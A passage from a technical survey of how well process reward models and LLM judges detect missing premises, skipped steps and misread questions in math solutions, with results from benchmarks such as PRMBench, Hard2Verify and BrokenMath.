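So a verifier can do well on natural errors after practicing on planted ones, at least when it has a strong teacher. But the comparison with the older PRM isn't a fair test of planted against natural errors, because GPRM had a newer base model and learned from written analyses, while the older PRM learned only from labels. The base model alone can make a large difference. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in the original ProcessBench tests with only a prompt.

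GPRM also receives more of the solution as input. When it judges a step, its input includes the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Without the later steps, its first-stage score fell from 72.3 to 56.3. Without either, the score was 57.0, almost the same as the older PRM's.

Later steps could be especially useful for detecting omissions. In the argument about square numbers that starts with "let n = 2k", they show that the solver never returns to odd numbers. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that giving the verifier access to later steps cut the share of cases in which it placed the first error at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute this largely to exploratory steps that look wrong until later steps justify them. They do not report results for solutions that omit a case.

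The second stage added only two points, and much of that came from fewer false alarms. On Omni-MATH, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.9% on sound solutions and from 67.3% to 70.1% on flawed ones. The training method changed at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the natural errors.

The natural errors in that stage were also a selected sample. PRM800K cuts solutions off at the first wrong step, so the team had the teacher model write the missing continuations and kept only the solutions that reached a wrong final answer. This filter would rarely keep an omission that didn't affect the final answer.

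Chen and colleagues worked in the opposite order. Their critic first learned from about 21,800 critiques of natural steps in PRM800K, then practiced on planted one-step edits in the adversarial game with the "sneaky generator". Its accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%, and its accuracy on natural steps from PRM800K rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. (These accuracies are not comparable with the F1 scores above.)

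The planted errors in this project were unusually close to natural ones. The generator had learned from pairs of PRM800K steps, one correct and one incorrect, that continued the same partial solution. McAleese and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy for unrealistic bugs. The result suggests that planted errors can improve a critic already trained on natural ones, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could replace natural ones.

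### Synthetic errors in arithmetic and Sudoku

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (December 2025) found a case in which training on planted errors transferred poorly. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, they tried to teach three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to notice and fix mistakes in their own working. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

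Every step was correct in 80% of the training solutions, and the rest had one to four planted errors each. The sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" followed every planted error, and the correct step came next. The training procedure ignored the models' predictions for the wrong steps, so the models learned to produce the admissions and corrections but not the errors.

To make the planted errors realistic for multiplication, the researchers studied the mistakes of models trained only on correct solutions and built a generator that produces similar ones, including many wrongly carried digits. They then collected 100 natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for each position where those errors occurred. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared among the planted ones, digit for digit.

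In the main test, the trained model continued solutions that had been cut off just after the first error. The planted errors came from the generator, and the natural ones came from a sibling model that had the same starting point but had trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Sibling's errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
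| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The models often recognized an error but failed to fix it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the errors made by its sibling model. When it failed to correct one of the sibling's errors, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time. Training on planted errors improved final-answer accuracy on multiplication by less than five points. On Sudoku, it improved accuracy by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

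Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between planted errors and the mistakes a model tends to make in a particular context. The mismatch may matter because a planted error is often a number the model gives low probability, and the model may learn to react to that low probability. A natural error is one that a closely related model gave high probability. The same wrong digits can therefore be harder to spot where the model is likely to write them than where someone plants them at random. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

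The Sudoku errors are closer to unjustified leaps than the multiplication errors are. Half of them were invalid moves, such as a number that breaks the rules. The other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number, so the choice was not yet justified, even if it later turned out to be right. When the researchers planted only invalid moves, the models did not learn to correct errors at all. Practice on plainly false steps evidently wasn't enough in this task, although the published results don't separate the two kinds of error. The check that planted errors covered the natural ones was done only for multiplication, so the planted Sudoku errors may have been less realistic.

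This experiment tests self-correction, which is harder in some ways than verification. The model has to stop partway through its own solution, unprompted, and flag the mistake in the next step. A step verifier is given a finished solution and told to look for errors, and it can be a different model with different tendencies. The result is therefore most relevant to a verifier built from the same base model as the solver. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might detect the errors anyway.

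Wu and colleagues briefly tried prompting language models to plant more realistic errors. The models often announced that they were making a mistake, or made mistakes that no solver would make. The researchers think better prompts might help, and that prompting may be the only practical way to plant errors at scale in more complicated reasoning.

### A direct comparison by type of failure

No published study appears to train one verifier on planted errors and an otherwise identical one on natural errors, then report results by type of failure. GPRM uses both kinds of error, but it changes the training method between them and reports only overall scores. FG-PRM reports results by type, but only for the six types it was trained on, and it does not include a version trained on natural errors.

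A fair comparison would need equally reliable labels for planted and natural errors, because changing the labels alone can shift a ProcessBench score by 27 points. A developer could start with natural solutions in which experts have marked the first error, then plant one error in a correct solution to each of the same problems. The two verifiers, one trained on each set, would have the same base model, number of examples and access to the later steps.

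The test set would take more work, because mathematicians would have to sort ProcessBench's 2,221 flawed solutions into slips, skipped justifications, unverified assumptions, dropped conditions and misread problems. The 521 that reach the right final answer would be a good place to start, since filters based on the final answer tend to remove such solutions from training sets.

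## Tests of verifiers on missing premises and skipped steps

Unlike ProcessBench, two later test sets record the type of each error, because their makers chose the type before planting the error. These sets can show whether a verifier misses more planted omissions than planted false statements, but not how well it finds omissions that occur naturally.

### Nine classes of planted error

The larger set, described in *PRMBENCH* (2025), has 6,216 items in nine classes. Song, Su and colleagues gave GPT-4o correct solutions from PRM800K and a description of one class of error. GPT-4o could change the question, alter steps or add new ones, and then listed the steps it had made wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and approved the change in over 92% of those.

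The class closest to omissions is "prerequisite sensitivity", whose solutions lack a premise, an assumption or a necessary condition. It therefore covers dropped conditions, unverified assumptions and some skipped justifications.

A verifier judges every step, and its score is the average of two F1 scores:

PRMScore = ½ F1 + ½ F1_neg.

F1 measures how well the verifier identifies correct steps, and F1_neg measures how well it identifies wrong ones. In the missing-prerequisite class, about 20 steps in 100 are wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best of the 14 open PRMs overall, flags roughly 5 of those 20 and 5 of the 80 correct steps. Its precision on wrong steps is 5/10 and its recall is 5/20, which gives an F1_neg of 0.33. Its F1 is 0.88, so the average of the two is about 61 on a 100-point scale, close to the published 60.3.

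The scale is easy to misread because a verifier that accepts every step in this class would score about 44, with an F1_neg of 0 and an F1 of 0.89 on correct steps.

| What GPT-4o planted | Open PRMs, average | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing prerequisite | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Rule from the wrong domain | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
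| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtle trap | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| False statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Confident false statement | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

(The ninth class has alternative correct solutions and no errors.)

People scored three points lower on missing prerequisites than on false statements, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 13 points lower. The human figures are rough because each comes from one person: three volunteers each took three classes, with 50 items per class.

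PRMs did even worse on redundant steps than on omissions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 5% of them. A redundant step is true and follows from the earlier ones, so training a PRM to reward correct steps doesn't teach it to penalize redundancy. Four prompted proprietary models did better on redundant steps, averaging 64.6. Their lowest class average was 61.6, for missing prerequisites.

### How many missing prerequisites verifiers catch

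The share of wrong steps that a verifier catches is easier to interpret than its PRMScore.

| Verifier | Missing prerequisites caught | False statements caught | Correct steps flagged, missing-prerequisite class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 24% | 51% | 6% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 42% | 62% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 55% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 69% | 20% |
| o1-mini | 33% | 70% | 11% |
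| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 69% | 17% |

Every verifier in the table caught a smaller share of missing prerequisites than of false statements. The three that caught the most missing prerequisites also wrongly flagged the largest number of correct steps, so some of their advantage may come from being stricter in general.

The general-purpose models were newer than most of the PRMs but not much better on this class. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 63.3, followed by GPT-4o at 62.5. Song and colleagues tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on a sample of 394 items, of which only about 48 belonged to this class. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are a poor guide to the best verifiers of late 2026.

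The weakness also depends on the test items. When the team applied a similar method to biology, chemistry and physics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored between 72.9 and 75.5 on missing prerequisites. It still scored higher on false statements, but only by four to seven points, down from 13.

### A missing condition with a false first line

One published item from the missing-prerequisite class began as the problem of finding all x with |x − 3| = 5. The correct solution splits the equation into x − 3 = 5 and x − 3 = −5 and gives 8 and −2. GPT-4o changed the equation to (√(x − 3))² = 5 and kept all five steps of the old solution. It also added a first step with the claim that the new equation is a special form of |x − 3| = 5.

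The new problem has only one real solution, because the square root requires x ≥ 3 and at x = −2 it would be the root of −5. The altered solution never uses this requirement, so it contains a dropped condition. GPT-4o produced this error mainly by altering the problem and keeping the solution, which is the only operation that could produce all four failures in the x ≥ 5 example.

But the added line makes the fault easier to find. The expression √((x − 3)²) equals |x − 3| for every x, while (√(x − 3))² equals it only when x is at least 3. A verifier can reject the first step for this reason without checking the solution for omissions.

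The wrong answer, −2, comes from the false line, since a solver who only forgot the condition would not have given it either. Squaring the root gives x − 3 = 5, so x = 8, and the solution would lack only a remark that 8 is at least 3.

The x ≥ 5 problem suggests a cleaner way to plant this failure. Suppose the original problem is to find all x with x + 7 = (x − 5)², and the solution gives 2 and 9. A developer could change the equation to √(x + 7) = x − 5 and add the first step "square both sides". That step and the algebra after it are valid, but 2 no longer solves the equation, because the left side is 3 and the right side is −3. The first wrong line is the one that gives both numbers as the answer.

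Other published items show that the classes overlap. In the false-statement class, GPT-4o made an unverified assumption by adding a 10% transaction fee to a currency problem that mentions no fee. An item in the trap class has a gap much like the unchecked smoothing of a surface in First Proof. Its solution applies the mean value theorem to the three components of a vector function. For each component, the theorem gives a point where the derivative equals the average rate of change. The solution assumes that all three points are the same, but they need not be.

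By contrast, a verifier needs almost no mathematics to catch the error in the example of a confident false statement. The solution correctly converts 1,000,000 lire to $1,250 but then changes the answer to 12,500 "after a closer look", so the verifier only has to compare two nearby lines.

Comparing the classes therefore does not cleanly compare absent text with false text. The items are also synthetic, even when GPT-4o rewrote the whole problem, because each began with a finished solution to a different problem. *Hard2Verify* objects that planted errors of this kind may not represent the errors models make naturally. A solver working from the problem alone would have no reason to open with a line connecting it to |x − 3| = 5.

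### Why absent text is hard to notice

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can detect missing text when no mathematical judgment is involved. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and lists of code changes. Each model received both the original and the shortened version and had to list the missing lines, a task a short program could do perfectly.

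The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on code changes. No model scored above 40.0 on code.

Three models also took a version of the test in which the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of removing lines. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. With lines removed, they scored between 30 and 74 on poems and between 29 and 36 on code.

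Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to weigh different positions in a text. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position to attend to. To test this, they marked every gap with the placeholder "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The placeholders also reveal how many gaps there are and where, which would help a human reader too.

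AbsenceBench does not test proofs, and its makers say that it does not cover omitted reasoning steps. A step verifier normally has no complete version to compare against, so it has to work out what the argument needs. But a gap in a proof can be detectable from the text itself, for example when a conclusion doesn't follow from the lines above it.

If the attention explanation is right, it matters how developers plant omissions. The false first line in the |x − 3| = 5 item works somewhat like a placeholder, because the verifier can examine it at the point where the condition is missing. If a deletion leaves every remaining line true, the verifier has no such line to examine. The AbsenceBench models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single gap in a proof may be hard to detect.

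### Omissions at different stages of a solution

Omissions can occur when a solver restates the problem, plans the work, draws a conclusion or combines earlier results. In *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 2,995 faulty solutions in which each step is labeled by its role, so that these stages can be told apart. A model trained for the purpose wrote the original solutions with these labels. GPT-4o then planted one of 20 types of error in each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro discarded items that did not contain the intended type.

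For four roles, the set includes both an incomplete and an unsound version of the step. The table gives the same kind of score as PRMBench.

| Role of the faulty step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, incomplete | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, unsound | o3-mini, incomplete | o3-mini, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the problem into parts | 61.7 | 58.4 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Gathers facts and principles | 61.8 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
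| Sets out a premise | 66.6 | 67.2 | 73.9 | 78.6 |
| Combines earlier results | 75.0 | 86.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |

(For gathered facts, the "unsound" column covers wrong or unsuitable information.)

Omissions were not always harder to detect than unsound steps. The PRM did slightly better on incomplete plans than on unsound ones, and about equally well on missing and unsound premises. Both verifiers did clearly worse on omissions in steps that combine results, where the unsound version is a wrong conclusion. Whether omissions are harder may therefore depend partly on how obvious the error is in the unsound version.

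The verifiers also did badly on misread problems. When the planted error was a restatement inconsistent with the original problem, the PRM scored 55.8 and o3-mini 62.4.

Scores for different roles are harder to compare. A bad restatement spoils about half of the steps in a solution, while a bad combination of results spoils about a quarter. A verifier that accepted everything would therefore score about 34 on restatements and 43 on combinations. Early errors may also be harder to recognize for reasons unrelated to their type.

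In one example, the solution to a differential equation contains an unknown constant C. Step 2 omits the plan to find C by substituting a known point, so C stays undetermined. The PRM accepted step 2 and flagged step 5. More generally, Li and colleagues found that the errors Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini reported tended to come later in the solution than the planted ones.

As in the argument about square numbers that begins "let n = 2k", a basic PRM can't determine at step 2 whether a later step will fill the omission. If the first-error label is at step 2, a PRM that flags the omission later is marked wrong.

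### Natural gaps in olympiad proofs

Unlike these two test sets, *Hard2Verify* contains natural failures, although its labels don't separate gaps from other errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Experts judged all 1,860 steps, with three rounds of review, which took more than 500 hours.

The annotators' instructions are unusually specific about omissions. Annotators must mark a step incorrect if it makes an unfounded leap or uses a theorem whose conditions the solver has not met. If a solver writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", they must check that the argument carries over, and they accept the step if it does.

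The annotators follow a separate rule for missing cases. If the derivation of an intermediate result omits a case, they mark the step that states the result. If the proof as a whole omits a case, they mark its last step, because no written step contains the omission.

Any step that depends on an earlier mistake also counts as incorrect. Under this rule, all six steps of the altered |x − 3| = 5 solution would be incorrect, but GPT-4o's explanation of that item identifies errors only in the first and last steps.

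| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 26% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97% | 37% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 1% |

Weak verifiers accept almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 90% of the incorrect steps and located the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

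These acceptance rates cover incorrect steps in general. Many of those steps are wrong only because of an earlier mistake, and others contain plain errors. The researchers did not count under-justified steps separately, but when they read Seed-OSS-36B's output on several olympiad problems, they found that the model repeatedly accepted partial or under-justified claims. They published two examples, the missing case in Claude Sonnet 4's proof and the general claim proved for only one input.

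Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same first-error task here. The stricter rule on justification may explain part of the drop, but the problems are also harder and the solvers stronger, so the comparison can't isolate the rule's effect.

gpt-oss-120B judged individual steps better with more reasoning. Its balanced score, which combines the two kinds of accuracy, rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

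### Stricter verifiers and false alarms

If weak verifiers accept too many flawed solutions, a developer can tell them to be more critical. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the drawbacks of doing this in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. They call accepting a flawed solution an under-critical mistake and rejecting a sound one an over-critical mistake.

On Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning located the first error in 12.8% of flawed solutions and accepted 94.0% of sound ones. With a stricter prompt, it located the first error in 18.0% of flawed solutions but accepted only 78.6% of sound ones.

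Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many solutions are flawed. If 80 of 100 solutions are sound and the same rates apply, a verifier given the stricter prompt would locate about one more error and reject about 12 more sound solutions.

A stricter prompt sometimes helps a verifier find more errors without rejecting more sound solutions. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning located 66.8% of the errors with a stricter prompt, up from 58.4%, and accepted 85.0% of the sound solutions, up from 83.0%. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained less than four points on errors and lost 26 points on sound solutions.

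The conflict is probably greatest for gaps, because readers disagree about how much a solver may leave out. A verifier with a looser standard than the annotators' will miss gaps, while a stricter one will report steps that are merely concise, as Huang and Yang's verifier sometimes did. Zhou and colleagues do not separate gaps from other faults, so their results don't test this argument.

One of their examples shows how a false alarm can resemble a complaint about a gap. A solution correctly multiplies the sides of a rectangle, 4 yards and 5 yards, to get an area of 20 square yards. The verifier rejected this step, calling the labeling of length and width unclear, although the labeling doesn't affect the area.

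The team also adjusted the verifier's strictness by changing its internal state. A verifier's critique usually gives each step of the solution its own paragraph. The researchers recorded the network's internal state at the break before paragraphs that wrongly accepted an error and before paragraphs that correctly rejected one. They then added the average difference between these states to the network's state while it judged new solutions. At the best setting, this cut under-critical mistakes on MATH problems by a third. A similar adjustment toward leniency cut over-critical mistakes by more than half.

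This suggests that a verifier can lean toward accepting or rejecting a step before it writes any analysis. In the under-critical cases the team examined, the critique often repeated the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. Repetition would help even less with an omission, since restating a step doesn't show what is missing from it.

Applying either adjustment to every solution brings back the tradeoff between missed errors and false alarms. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to predict whether a whole solution is correct, and used its prediction to choose which adjustment to apply. With this method, FARE-20B, a model already trained as a verifier, located 37.3% of the errors on Hard2Verify, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of the sound solutions, up from 76.2%.

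A verifier can therefore improve on both counts, but it may improve less on omissions. The classifier learned from solutions labeled by an automatic process that includes several PRMs. If those PRMs accept solutions with missing premises, as the PRMBench models often did, the classifier will learn to treat some of these solutions as correct. The method will then make the verifier more lenient toward missing premises, when it should make it stricter.

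## Tests that remove or alter the question

A verifier has to use the question to catch the solution that misreads x ≥ 5 as x ≤ 5 in the algebra problem (find all x ≥ 5 with x + 7 = (x − 5)²). But step verifiers' scores may not depend much on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by deleting or changing the question and leaving the solution unchanged.

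### Deleting, swapping and renumbering

The team tested two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two scorers based on Llama 3.1, one PRM and one outcome reward model. The questions ranged from grade-school word problems to olympiad problems, and each had 32 model-written solutions. A solution's reward r was the PRM's score for its final step. The team then altered the input, obtained a new reward r*, and recorded the size of the change, |r − r*|.

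They edited the question in three ways, deleting it, replacing it with a different one, or replacing its numbers with random ones. They also cut the solution in three ways, removing the first half, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

With the smaller Skywork PRM, deleting the question generally changed the reward less than any other edit. Swapping in another question changed it more. Randomizing the question's numbers had the largest effect of the three question edits, especially on GSM8K, where solutions tend to repeat many of those numbers.

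These shifts are hard to interpret because an absolute difference doesn't show direction, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 counts the same as a rise from 0.2 to 0.9. When the numbers in the question change, a correct solution should lose nearly all its reward, while a wrong one should stay near zero. The published distributions mix the two. Random numbers can also make a question absurd (for example, 40 of the 12 children go home), so some of the shift may come from the absurdity and not from the mismatch between question and solution.

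Deleting the question also had little effect on how the PRM ranked several solutions to the same problem. The ranking changed more when the researchers deleted the first half of each solution or swapped the question for another.

### Picking the best solution without the question

Xu and colleagues also had each scorer pick the best of N solutions to a problem, and averaged the accuracy over four collections. With the 1.5B Skywork PRM, the chosen solutions were right 66.2%, 66.2% and 66.5% of the time for N = 4, 8 and 16. Without the question, the figures were 65.3%, 66.0% and 66.1%.

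The PRM added only about two points to the 64.4% the solver got with no selection, so the small drop in accuracy from deleting the question is weak evidence that the question hardly matters. Deleting it removed half of that gain at N = 4 and about a fifth at N = 16, though differences this small may be chance. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy was higher without the question at all three values of N, by as much as 1.8 points (nine problems), and it is hard to see how hiding the question could have helped.

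Selection can improve accuracy more when the solver is weaker. The table gives average accuracy at N = 8 for Qwen2.5-Math 7B (the solver in the figures above) and Llama 3.2 1B.

| Solver and scorer | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Question swapped | Second half of solution deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Skywork PRM 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Skywork PRM 7B | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
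| Llama 1B, Llama outcome model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama 1B, Llama PRM | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

For the Llama solver, deleting the question removed 3.0 points of the outcome model's 10.4-point gain and 1.9 points of the PRM's 8.2-point gain. Swapping the question eliminated both gains. A scorer that didn't use the question would have picked the same solutions after either change, so these scorers do use it.

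(The last column is not a test of omissions. A scorer that sees only the first half of a solution has lost the final answer as well as the reasoning.)

### Why a missing question costs so little

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and depend much less on understanding the problem. The deletion test is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a solution usually restates its question. Step 1 of the correct algebra solution contains the whole equation and step 4 gives the condition, so a verifier that reads only the solution can more or less reconstruct the question. A swapped question is different because it contradicts the solution.

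The result also depends on how often the verifier needs to compare the solution with the question. Suppose that 5 of a solver's 100 wrong solutions misread the question and the other 95 contain errors visible in the solution itself. Even a verifier that catches every misreading would miss only 5 more errors without the question. Accuracy may therefore drop only slightly even if the verifier makes this comparison well, because few solutions require it.

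The strong reaction to changed numbers is more encouraging. A PRM that reacts when the question contains 12 and the solution contains 21 would probably catch a miscopied number. But many of the misreadings that matter in proofs leave every number in place, as does reading x ≥ 5 as x ≤ 5. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents for writing proofs, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or restricted the domain, much like the silent reformulations in First Proof. The resulting proof may be correct for the wrong problem. Xu and colleagues did not test changes of this kind separately.

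A test that isolates them would need two questions and two solutions. Let q₁ be the algebra problem with x ≥ 5 and q₂ the same problem with x ≤ 5. Let s₁ be the valid solution to q₁, which gives 9, and s₂ the valid solution to q₂, which gives 2. If r(q, s) is the verifier's score for solution s under question q, compute

D = r(q₁, s₁) + r(q₂, s₂) − r(q₁, s₂) − r(q₂, s₁).

A verifier that ignores the question gets D = 0, even if it much prefers one solution's style, because each solution's score is added once and subtracted once. A verifier that gives 1 to right solutions and 0 to wrong ones gets D = 2. Repeating the calculation with reworded versions of each question would show how much of the score depends on phrasing.

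*Poolwise* (2026) describes a similar protocol for general-purpose reward models. The protocol scores each response under its own prompt, random other prompts, the most similar prompts in the data set, related prompts that ask for something else, and rewordings of its own prompt. For mathematics, a developer would also need valid solutions to the altered questions, which FormalRx lacks.

Results for one PRM may not hold for another. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing the question with an unrelated one typically cut the reward from Skywork's 7B PRM by about 0.8, while the reward from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B mostly stayed high. Their training objectives may explain the difference. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, which depends on the question. Qwen's PRM is trained to find the first wrong step, and in a sound solution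 to a different question, no step may look wrong.

None of the scorers in these experiments was trained only on planted errors, so the experiments can't show whether training on planted errors makes a verifier more or less likely to use the question. Newer verifiers have also replaced these scorers.

### Restatements that do not match the question

The closest published test of a misread problem is part of *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, the test set by Li and colleagues. In 313 of its items, the faulty step restates the problem and is usually the first or second step. Some of these restatements are inconsistent with the question, and others contain a factual error. A verifier can reject a factual error without looking at the question, but it normally has to compare the restatement with the question to find an inconsistency.

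| Verifier | Restatement inconsistent with the question | Restatement with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.8 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 72.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| o3-mini | 62.4 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 60.5 |

(The scores are of the same kind as PRMBench's.)

Seven of the 11 verifiers in the full comparison did worse on inconsistent restatements than on factual errors, three did better, and one scored the same. The two types share only 313 items, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference, but DeepSeek-R1's gap of 21 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

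Even in these items, the misreading is probably easier to detect than many natural ones, because the solution states its version of the problem on a separate line. A solver who forgets the condition x ≥ 5 may never write out the problem without it. PRMBench's altered |x − 3| = 5 problem has the same limitation, since its added first line reveals the mismatch.

### Flawed questions and misread questions

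Several other test sets instead alter questions to test whether models notice that a question is defective. The altered questions lack necessary information, contradict themselves or ask for a proof of something false. This differs from misreading, where the question is sound but the solution answers a different one.

The algebra problem can be flawed in each of these ways. "Find all x ≥ a" lacks information if a has no given value. Adding the condition x < 5 to x ≥ 5 makes the problem contradictory. "Prove that 6 is the only solution from 5 upwards" requires proving a false statement, since the two sides are 13 and 1 at x = 6. Deleting "x ≥ 5" produces a different but sound question, with the answers 2 and 9, so removing a condition can create either a flawed question or a sound one.

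*MathClean* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 4,000 questions, later renamed MathDebugger, half of which are flawed. Qwen2.5-72B produced the questions by rewriting problems from GSM8K and MATH, and graduate students checked and labeled them. The flaws are unclear wording, missing conditions, contradictions and unrealistic scenarios, such as a skipping contest in which one child completes 1.5 more skips than another.

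MathDebugger tested three PRMs only on answers to valid questions, so it has no results for PRMs on flawed ones. Each PRM treated the whole answer as a single step. General language models did judge whether questions were sound or flawed. On samples of the harder questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 77% correctly, GPT-4o 72% and Qwen2.5-72B 70%.

Missing conditions were also among the hardest flaws to repair. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 94% of unrealistic questions and 90% of badly worded ones, but only 56% of contradictory ones and 52% of those with a missing condition. GPT-4o's figures were similar. Missing conditions may be hard to repair partly because the rest of the question doesn't always determine what the condition was.

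OpenAI's o1 failed on a geometry question that gave an angle as either 30° or 45°, although the other conditions together allowed only one value. It treated the two values as alternatives and checked that each step was locally consistent, but did not combine all the conditions. This failure resembles the local-to-global gaps in research proofs, except that the conflict was in the question.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) asks models to prove false theorems. GPT-5-mini turned problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements, using the original solutions as a guide. A former IMO medalist reviewed them, leaving 504. One original problem is to find all functions f, defined on very large integers, with f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The false version is to prove that a nonzero function with this property exists.

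The models in this test were solvers, not step verifiers. GPT-5 wrote a "proof" of the false statement in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2%. Ability to solve the original problem helped GPT-5 but did not protect it. On the proof problems, it accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% of the time when it could not. (Both models are now more than a year old.)

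In one experiment, two Qwen3 models also judged their own responses. Each model wrote four responses to a false statement and compared them in a knockout tournament to choose the best. This lowered the rate of false proofs by 5.4 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger. Both rates remained far above what a perfect judge would have achieved with the same candidates, so the models often chose a false proof when a more truthful response was available.

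That is a failure of verification, but not a failure to detect a misread question. A false statement has no valid proof, so any attempt to prove that exact statement must contain an unsupported step. A verifier could reject the proof by finding that step, without realizing that the statement is false, but a solution to a misread problem may have no such step.

The two kinds of failure overlap when a solver repairs a false question without saying so. Petrov and colleagues label a response "Corrected" if it restores the original theorem but does not disprove the altered one. They prefer an explicit correction but do not count a silent one as a failure, since the model has not endorsed anything false. For a step verifier, though, a silent correction is much like a misreading, because the solution may validly prove a different statement from the one in the question.

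Silent corrections became more common when solvers were told to check the problem first. With this instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34 points, and across models the improvement came mainly from "Corrected" responses. The judge that sorted the responses agreed with human labels 95% of the time, but it had the original problem alongside the altered one. A step verifier normally has only the question as posed, so it would have to detect the substitution by comparing that question with what the proof establishes.

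## Checks designed for gaps and altered problems

To catch a silent correction, a verifier has to work out what a proof establishes and compare that with the question. Developers can tell a model to do this and to look for missing justifications. Some have gone further and built systems around such checks, or trained verifiers on proofs that experts graded.

### Prompts for particular faults

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge human-graded olympiad proofs without seeing a reference solution. The models were two frontier models (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and four smaller open ones. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. With ordinary grading prompts, the models averaged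 between 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

The smaller models rejected sound proofs about as often as the frontier models did, but they accepted more flawed ones. In these cases, the researchers found that a judge sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it, and at other times supplied the missing argument itself and passed the proof. A judge that supplies missing arguments can easily miss an omission. In the algebra problem (find all x ≥ 5 with x + 7 = (x − 5)²), it may fill in the reason for excluding 2 and fail to flag that the solution never gives one.

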